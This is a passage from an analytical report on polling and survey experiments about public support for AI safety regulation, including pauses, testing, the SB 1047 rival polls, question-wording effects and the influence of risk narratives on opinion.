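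Elsey and Moss also found that people who worried more about AI, or who thought extinction more likely, were more favourable to a pause. But much of the support for this drastic measure in 2023 came from people without strong fears about AI. That year, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Even if all of the other 28% had supported the pause, the remaining 23 points of support would have come from people who hardly worried, which is about a third of that group.

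### An international agreement

Support is lowest for international coordination, although a majority still favours it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Coordinating with allies is also easier than reaching an agreement that includes China, which would matter most to the race between American and Chinese laboratories and would need inspections that each side could trust. The Maryland survey found bipartisan support for a treaty on AI, but that treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons and would not restrict the development of general AI systems.

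The best evidence on whether rivalry with China makes people reject international oversight comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults on a probability panel in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI that high. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, 72% also answered 6 or more. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, more than half of those who picked a type of organisation chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

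Sargent and colleagues used a regression to find what predicted each choice, compared with "none of the above". With the other predictors held fixed, each extra point of importance that people gave to oversight multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23, so someone who rated oversight 10 had nearly three times the odds of someone who rated it 5. For the US government, the multiplier was 1.12, which makes the odds about 1.7 times as high for the same five-point difference. People more concerned about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government, but this concern had no clear association with choosing a multinational partnership.

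The people who most want AI overseen tend to favour international bodies, and fear of China doesn't seem to deter them. However, the researchers didn't name the members of the partnership, so a respondent worried about Beijing may have imagined one made up of Canada, Japan and Britain. Running AI systems is also different from policing the companies that run them.

### Technical and severe measures

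The table collects the most recent question on each measure, along with the percentages the pollsters published. "Unsure" includes people who gave no answer.

| Measure | What people judged | For | Against | Unsure | Date and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Required, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% | 5% | Sept 2026, adults |
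| Safety testing (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters |
| Government testing (AI Policy Institute) | National-security tests of the most capable models | 59% | 23% | 18% | June 2026, same sample |
| Approval (AI Policy Institute) | Formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 16% | June 2026, same sample |
| Agency (MediaPost) | Bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% | – | – | Published Oct 2026, voters |
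| Compute limit (Bullock and colleagues) | Global ban on the largest data centres | Average 4.64 out of 7 | – | – | May–July 2023, 1,099 adults |
| Pause and ban (Common Dreams) | Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% | Sept 2026, over 1,300 likely voters |
| Superintelligence (Mousicos) | Opposition to companies building it | 58% | – | – | Sept 2026, 1,000 registered voters |
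| Stopping for now (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | 47% chose slowing down | 23% chose another option or none | Sept 2026, adults |
| Coordination abroad (AI Policy Institute) | Common standards with allies | 55% | 26% | 19% | June 2026, same sample |

Comparing rows from different pollsters is risky because adults and likely voters answered different kinds of question. The AI Policy Institute's four support-or-oppose items allow a fairer comparison because the same people answered them all. Support falls from 71% for safety testing to 65% for formal review, 59% for government testing and 55% for coordination with allies. Confusion about technical details probably doesn't explain the drop, since unsure answers rise only from 16% to 19% while opposition doubles from 13% to 26%. The less popular proposals involve national security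 or foreign partners, which gives people something specific to dislike. The drop may have less to do with the proposals becoming more technical than with their becoming clearer about who is in charge.

Severity has a larger effect, but mainly when people compare a severe measure with a mild one. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), by researchers from MIT and a training programme in AI safety, found this pattern across 18 proposals in a March 2025 survey of 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York. A majority supported 17 of the proposals, and 75% of all answers were "support" or "strong support". Labelling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%, and slowing the overall pace of AI development had the least, at 38%. Weighted equally, the 17 proposals other than slowing development averaged 77%. Of the answers from liberal-leaning respondents, 80% were supportive,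 compared with 67% from conservative-leaning respondents.

That 38% is lower than the support for slowing AI down in other polls. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in an August 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Americans preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, or 72% and 15% in a more detailed version. The choices offered probably explain more of the gap than timing or sample size, since the larger figure is older and chance alone would move a result from 300 people by only about 5 or 6 points. People who are content with today's pace will choose slowing down over speeding up, but they can reject slowing down when asked only whether they support it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which offered more options, 49% thought AI was developing too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. Respondents in the 18-proposal survey had also just seen a list of specific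 safeguards, which some may have felt made a general slowdown unnecessary.

### What people know about the measures

Very few surveys have tested whether people understand the measures they approve of. One exception is the 2023 German survey, which found that most people hadn't heard of the European law they were judging. Elsey and Moss warned the same year that they might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot about a subject they have never considered. In the standard demonstration, published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

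People who are sure that something should happen are often unsure about the details, which is one sign of thin knowledge. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of February and March 2026, only 1% of 1,330 adults were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or enough to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The difference is large, though some of that 33% may have wanted both to act.

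People can be more certain about a safety measure than about the danger it addresses. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 63% thought AI could be put to dangerous use in the next few years, such as developing weapons or blackmailing users, and 20% were unsure. Only 9% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute were unsure about an off switch. This can be rational, because a precaution can be worth having even if the danger is unlikely.

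Public ignorance matters more for some measures than for others. Most people couldn't describe a clinical trial, but they know that new drugs can harm patients and that someone competent should check them. They can reasonably hold the same view of AI testing and leave the details to specialists. A compute limit is harder to delegate because the whole policy is a number, and a badly chosen one could be useless or very costly. However, when the Future of Life Institute measured participants' understanding of AI, those who knew more tended to see both its benefits and its risks, and to want tighter safeguards.

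### Whom people trust to run them

Americans trust independent experts most, as Navigator's October survey found, though pollsters describe the experts differently. *AI Governance*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, reports that 71% trust independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and technology companies.

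The result for companies varies the most between polls. Fathom's 61% is far above the 24% in Quinnipiac's poll who had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the 21% in Navigator Research's survey who picked AI companies as regulators. Respondents in Fathom's poll could evidently trust several groups at once, and "tech companies" includes firms whose phones and search engines people have used for years, while the leaders of AI companies are a few executives in the news. In the AI Policy Institute's August 2023 poll, 82% distrusted technology executives to regulate AI themselves.

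Support for international bodies also depends on how surveys describe them. "International scientific organizations" ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's survey, while 21% chose international bodies in Navigator's survey, which gave a body run by the United Nations as its example. The word "scientific" probably attracts people whom "United Nations" puts off. This matters for a treaty because a treaty organisation would answer to governments.

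Poll results on the federal government also conflict. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted it to lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to. But Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one, and another in which 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. These findings can both be true, since a person can trust the governor more than Congress and still think fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable. "Politicians in Congress" is also an unflattering description of a federal regulator. Public Citizen chose its polls for a campaign against federal limits on state AI laws, so its selection may favour the states.

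RAND's respondents were the least decided. Their most common answer to whom they would trust to manage and operate advanced AI was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, which fits Balara's finding that voters don't agree on who should regulate AI. The answer could equally mean that people had considered the options and trusted none of them. People with no opinion might accept whatever licensing agency Congress creates, whereas people who distrust every institution on the list could support licensing in a poll and then resent the agency.

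## How question wording and trade-offs change the answer

Many of the polls showing large majorities for AI safety rules come from organisations that want such rules and wrote the questions. Opponents suspect that the wording produces the majorities. There was a test of this suspicion in California in 2024, when supporters and opponents of one bill polled the state within weeks of each other and got opposite results.

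### Rival polls on one bill

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and pay for the harm if they neglected precautions. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians about the bill on 9 July. They read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and expected red tape to drive companies out of the state. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

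A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against. These respondents first read an estimate that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. Immediately afterwards, they read that small startups could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that firms might leave and take jobs with them. They read no argument for the bill and nothing about the dangers it addressed.

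The reference to startups in the Chamber's poll question was misleading. As The American Prospect pointed out, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than any known model was thought to have cost. The Chamber replied that its question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

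| Date in 2024 | Who commissioned the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | – |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | – |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute, with wording agreed with a sceptic | 62% | 25% |

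The September poll is the most trustworthy of these. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and 62% of 1,018 likely voters still supported it. Support fell as the opposition's case grew longer. When voters weighed fuller arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After reading which well-known people and groups were on each side, 48% sided with supporters such as Elon Musk and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 33% with opponents such as Nancy Pelosi. By then some respondents were probably judging the politicians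 more than the bill.

Even the agreed wording may have favored the bill. The main objection it included was that the law would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. But in the same poll only 31% worried more about concentrated power, while 54% worried more about criminals and other bad actors using AI. The Chamber's warning about lost jobs might have persuaded more people.

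Support differed by 34 points between the Chamber's poll and the agreed one, far more than any change in American opinion on AI regulation since 2023. Wording can clearly turn a majority into a minority, but the Chamber had to leave the bill's purpose out of its question to do this, and even then it didn't find majority opposition.

### The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll

The AI Policy Institute has published the most detailed recent poll on safety measures, and it is open about its aims. It describes its mission by saying that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that politicians must "act aggressively" to regulate AI. The institute wrote the questionnaire and surveyed 1,007 likely voters on opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It reports that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest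 objection, but the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support this claim for the forced choices.

| Option that won | Option that lost | Objection to the winner in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | None | 78%–8% |
| Mandatory guardrails | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | None | 66%–21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | None | 63%–17% |
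| Required government review | Voluntary review | None | 65%–22% |
| Safety review before release | No new reviews, focus on "AI opportunity" | American firms must stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69%–19% |
| Review like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | Red tape and slower American innovation | 68%–20% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62%–24% |
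| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres with no AI rules | None | 73%–6% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with no AI rules | None | 57%–21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No local data centres | None | 47%–38% |

The first three rows are the institute's headline results, and they come from questions that mention no downside to regulation. Under "no regulation", all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to stop their models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The question did not mention concerns that such rules would delay new medicines or favour the biggest firms. Another question asked voters which mattered more, keeping AI away from "America's enemies" or giving developers the freedom to innovate. Unsurprisingly, 71% chose the first and 17% the second.

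Objections made little visible difference in the forced-choice questions that included them. Review beat the alternative by 65% to 22% without an objection and by 68% to 20% with a warning about red tape. Support may be firm, but the objections were also mild. For example, in the question about foreign competitors, voters read one sentence on competition and then an option listing cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure.

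In another set of questions, respondents read a fuller version of both sides' arguments and then supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Proposal | What critics say, according to the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
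| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Legal disputes, leaked company secrets | 69% | 14% |
| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, officials controlling products | 65% | 19% |
| Permanent legal status for the federal AI testing office | Bureaucracy, government influence | 64% | 17% |
| Export controls | Lost competitiveness, rivals building their own industries | 64% | 16% |
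| National-security testing by government | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

Support averaged 65% across these eight proposals and opposition 18%. Three statements came without any objection, and voters could only agree or disagree with them. Agreement averaged 84% and disagreement 7%. One of the three asserted that there is "a serious risk of losing control" before asking whether Congress should address it. The 19-point difference is a rough guide to how much a stated objection lowers support, though the statements also covered vaguer goals, and some people agree with almost anything.

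The institute's 2024 survey on SB 1047 gives a cleaner estimate because the same people judged the whole bill with arguments from both sides, then eight of its provisions with no arguments. The provisions averaged 65% support and 9% opposition, while the bill had 59% support and 20% opposition. A short counterargument therefore seems to reduce support by less than ten points but can double opposition.

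Support ranged from 59% to 78% across the June poll's eight wordings of the oversight question, and the AI Policy Institute concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question. It says it used split-sample experiments, in which different people see different versions, but its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that essentially the whole sample answered at least six of the eight. Someone who has just supported a formal safety review will feel some pressure to prefer required review to voluntary review a moment later, so eight similar results from the same people are weaker evidence than eight separate polls would be. Voters had also read about bioweapons several times before they chose between guardrails and no regulation.

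To check its method, the institute paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. Because the wording was identical, this supports the quality of the panel but can't reveal a slant in the questions. A better check is a balanced question from a sponsor without a stake in AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university institute, asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. In response, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said too little. Most Americans evidently want more regulation regardless of who asks.

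In the June poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI and 44% supported formal review, compared with 73% and 74% of those over 65. The objection to review may have persuaded younger voters because they feared AI less. Careless answers, which are common among young people on opt-in panels, could also produce this pattern.

### Safety against speed and against China

Slower development is the trade-off people accept most readily. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% chose to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, which had more reason to hope for the opposite result. But the wording may have raised support, because the alternative was to weaken existing rules and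 "data security" appeals to people who have never thought about dangerous AI models.

Falling behind China is a harder trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the American polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead in AI to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters were already pessimistic in February 2026, when 70% of the 1,741 registered voters the firm surveyed expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better.

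Support for caution varied widely in other polls that mentioned China. In Balara's Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose "careful" development over racing ahead of countries like China. But in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service (2026), 43% considered limited regulation the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict rules that might let China take the lead. The ten-point margin is probably a better guide to support for a contested law, because voters compared two dangers instead of comparing a danger with carefulness.

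People also differ in how much they care about losing to China. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Democrats who don't care about leadership give up nothing by choosing safety over it, so the trade-off is a hard choice mainly for Republicans. This may also explain part of the partisan gap in support for regulation.

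Support for international cooperation on AI depends on the alternative offered. Among people who took a side in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 68% favoured shared safety standards. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the country should coordinate with others on AI or act independently, and only 51% chose coordination. Acting independently has its own appeal, especially to Republicans (six in ten chose it), whereas opposing safety standards means rejecting something that sounds sensible.

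### Six British trade-offs

*UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, uses a YouGov survey that offered British adults a defensible position on each side of six questions. The survey ran in November and December 2025, with a weighted sample of 2,774.

| Protective option | Permissive option | Protective | Permissive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI | Trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily | 78% | 10% | 11% |
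| Creators must give permission and receive payment | AI firms need copyrighted material to keep Britain competitive | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| American AI makes Britain too dependent | American AI keeps Britain at the cutting edge | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Tighter limits on children's use of AI | Children should use AI to prepare for a digital world | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| Digital ID gives officials and firms too much power to track people | Digital ID makes services simpler to use | 51% | 35% | 14% |
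| Never share health records with private companies | Share anonymised records to develop treatments | 48% | 41% | 11% |

Only the first row concerns a safety measure, and it has the largest majority. In that row, 44% strongly preferred government powers and 2% strongly preferred voluntary safety. But the alternative was unusually weak. People who chose government powers did not have to accept more expensive software or a slower health service. They only had to stop relying on companies that few people trusted. In the same survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 58% of the sample chose government powers while doubting that the government could use them well. Many of them probably chose government powers because they thought the alternative was worse.

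The majorities are smallest where the permissive option offers something useful to the respondent personally. The protective option led by 7 points when the alternative offered new treatments and by 16 when it offered simpler access to services, but by 53 on copyright, where the alternative offered national competitiveness. These are different policies, so the benefit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern suggests that support for safety measures would fall further if people thought they would lose something they use. The summary of *UK Compass*, which offers advice to campaigners, describes the public as picking safety "every time".

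The report recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" because the idea appeals to supporters of both the Greens and the right-wing party Reform UK. It bases this advice on a question about a different subject, in which 63.5% chose reining in billionaires and 27.1% chose supporting business and engineers to drive growth. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would see a licensing rule as a way of restraining billionaires.

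### "Ban" against "standards"

Campaigners often advise each other to ask for "standards" and never for a "ban". *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you*, a web page promoting message testing, claims that the word "ban" lowers support by 9 to 20 points. Elsewhere, the page gives the same range as the advantage of "standards" over both "ban" and "regulation". It attributes the figure to research on more than 60,000 people but names no study, and without the original research the figure isn't evidence.

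The idea is plausible, since harsh wording has reduced support in well-designed experiments on other subjects. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question about speeches against democracy. The share of people who said the United States should not "allow" such speeches was about 20 points higher than the share who said it should "forbid" them, though the two answers are equivalent.

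For AI, the closest comparison is within the June poll, where 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 63% chose a rule making more powerful systems illegal until research proves them safe, even when the only alternative was no regulation. Both rules prohibit something until a condition is met. The 19-point gap could come from the words "ban" and "illegal", but the second rule would also take effect sooner, since it covers any system stronger than today's, and voters had to choose it over an alternative.

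Support for the ban fell to 21% when voters could choose guardrails instead. At least 48% of the sample must have agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI and also preferred guardrails to a ban. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the guardrails included preventing AI from evading human control. But a campaigner who cites the 82% as support for a halt is counting many people who preferred guardrails.

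Polling on data centres has the same problem. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested two replies to an argument for building more of them. Building with protections for consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44, while slowing or stopping construction had +4. The second reply also mentioned "rampant construction" and "tech billionaires", so we can't attribute the 40-point gap solely to the call to slow or stop construction. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to describe the same rule as a ban to half the sample and as a standard to the other half.

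### When people can say they don't know

Offering a "not sure" option lowers support without necessarily raising opposition, and the option matters most when the question concerns a real decision. In the 2024 SB 1047 survey, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it, while 15% were against and 38% were unsure. Respondents were also more often unsure about proposals with more administrative detail, with 20% unsure about an emergency shutdown requirement and 34% unsure about a new state office to oversee developers, which 53% supported.

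People who are unsure still answer when a question has no "not sure" option. The same respondents judged, without that option, whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Sixty percent said just right and 25% said not aggressive enough, so at least 23% of the sample chose one of those two answers without being sure that legislators should pass the bill. Most of them probably chose "just right" because it was the safest answer to a question they hadn't considered. A "just right" majority like this is poor evidence that voters have judged how strict a rule should be.

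Counting every undecided respondent as an opponent would also leave clear support for most measures. In the June poll, support for formal review would still have been 65%. The exceptions are the closer results, such as coordination with other countries, where the split would be 55% to 45%.

### What an imagined cost can't show

People who choose safety over speed in a survey don't have to live with slower development. Economists have measured the effect of hypothetical choices about goods by comparing what some people say they would pay with what others actually pay. In a 2001 review of 29 such studies, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average when the payment was hypothetical. Nobody has run an equivalent study for AI rules, and voting on a law differs from buying something, but surveys probably overstate support for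 these rules too.

Pollsters also don't say how large the trade-off would be. "Slower innovation" might mean a chatbot arriving two months late or a cancer drug arriving five years late, and "falling behind China" might mean a slightly worse model or a lost war. A respondent may support safety if the loss is small but not if it is large. None of these polls varied the size of the trade-off, which a pollster could do by asking random groups about delays of six months, two years or ten years.

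Some people may not believe that regulation has the downside a question describes. Most of Change Research's respondents in 2025 wanted both strict rules and American leadership. A voter who thinks that testing models won't help China can accept the trade-off in the question without feeling that they are giving anything up. In a real campaign, companies would spend heavily to convince that voter that the downside is real, and supporters of testing would try to show that it isn't.

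## How descriptions of the danger change policy preferences

Experiments can test whether worry causes support for regulation by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI. Alarming descriptions usually make AI seem more dangerous. In experiments that also measured support for regulation, it generally rose too, though often by less. The one team that surveyed its respondents again about two months later found no remaining difference between the groups.

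### Whether warnings raise worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about extinction on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

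Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing. Even after reading these headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

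Hoes and Gilardi tested the common accusation that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. But they also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely, and neither shift reappeared in the larger third experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

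Critics can still argue that concern about extinction could crowd present harms out of politics, even if each reader can worry about both, because newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. An experiment on individual readers can't rule this out, because it could happen without changing what any of them thinks about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI and about AI governance, but their article analyses only ratings of how likely AI's possible effects are and how much they would matter. It is good evidence that warnings change how dangerous people think AI is, but it doesn't show whether they change support for safety measures.

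Longer warnings can change opinions in one sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control. Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems that either described the software as thinking and deciding or avoided such language. The difference in wording had little or no effect on nearly all their opinions, so the content of a warning probably matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

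The loss of confidence in testing could change policy preferences, because a person who doubts that tests can catch a dangerous system has less reason to want them and more reason to want a ban. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the change in questions may explain part of the drop. They also compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, and didn't ask about policy.

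### Whether support for regulation follows

An American experiment in May 2024 measured beliefs about AI and support for regulating it, with about 3,000 people in the final analysis. The control group read only a short definition of AI. Two other groups also read a mock news article of about 400 words, either optimistic or pessimistic, on how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, readers of the pessimistic article expected effects 0.80 points worse than the control group did and were 0.67 points less favourable to developing AI further. They rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important, about a quarter of the change in their expectations. The optimistic article improved expectations by 0.40 points without making regulation seem less important.

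These effects may be somewhat too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article to read, ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two groups given an article. If the groups started out equal in size, the study lost about a third of the people given an article, and those who stayed may have cared more about AI to begin with.

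Both articles in that experiment dealt with everyday matters, but Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, covers existential risk ("x-risk"). She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group.

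All three articles increased support for an FDA-like agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Support for a six-month pause rose most after the frightening article. People who felt more fear were more supportive of both measures, but support for the agency also depended on whether people thought regulation would work and whether they found the article credible. Readers found the frightening article less credible.

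These results fit the demand view, but Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader from a group that campaigns on existential risk pointed out that, with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The emotions also weren't assigned at random, and a person who was already inclined towards a pause may have felt more fear when reading about extinction.

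The largest experiment that measured policy preferences was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted growth and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much the other groups differed from this one, in percentage points.

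| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The balanced statement gave people both sides, so it came closer to a real debate than anything else in these experiments. It raised demand for intervention about three-fifths as much as the pessimistic statement did. But people who wanted intervention more didn't have a clearer idea of what it should be. Support for tighter rules on technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose slightly after every statement, even the optimistic one. The statements may simply have reminded people that governments can act.

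The pessimistic statement also didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the other two statements had that effect. Stated willingness is a weak measure, since about 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions and only around 3% did so on the website, although the survey company allowed the link to appear only at the end.

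Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, also studied fear for jobs. They gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and expected support for regulation to rise, especially among people who did the kind of work described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. One explanation is that a warning about jobs persuades people only if they know enough about technology to see how it would affect them.

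Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a similar experiment in June with 1,500 planned participants. Some were to watch a video on how technology replaces workers, and others a video on how it makes them more productive. One of the main outcomes is an index of support for regulating AI. A control video on an unrelated economic theory lets the researchers tell whether learning about lost jobs increases demand for AI rules or only for redistribution.

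### Policy views that change without more worry

People can also change their minds about policy without becoming more afraid for themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they all did three writing and reading tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. The researchers encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told 537 not to.

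People who used ChatGPT were no more likely than the others to fear losing their jobs to technology, and they were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some uses of it. But they were more favourable to state-funded retraining and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think the users expected to gain from AI themselves but saw that others might lose, and wanted the government to help those people. This is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it directly. The rise in support for retraining came entirely from men. People answered the retraining question first, so they may have placed themselves further to the left to be consistent with that answer.

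The important result for safety measures is that perceived threat and support for limits on AI fell together, as the demand view predicts, though seeing how useful ChatGPT is could have lowered both separately. The rise in support for retraining fits the grievance view better, since it shows that concern about jobs can lead people to support policies that don't restrict AI. Persuading people that AI will disrupt work could therefore increase support for retraining without changing support for licensing.

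### Why support can stay still when concern rises

A message can only win over people who don't already support a measure. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 36% didn't want politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by a net 6.7 points, or nearly a fifth of that 36%. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% favoured an off switch for powerful AI, so a message that won over the same share of the remaining 14% would raise support by less than 3 points.

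The table assumes that a message persuades one in five of those who remain. The last column shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

| Support before the message | Left to persuade | Rise in support | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (a pause, in Elsey and Moss's 2023 poll) | 49% | 10 points | About 400 |
| 64% (intervention, in Battiston and colleagues' control group) | 36% | 7 points | About 660 |
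| 86% (an off switch) | 14% | 3 points | About 2,200 |

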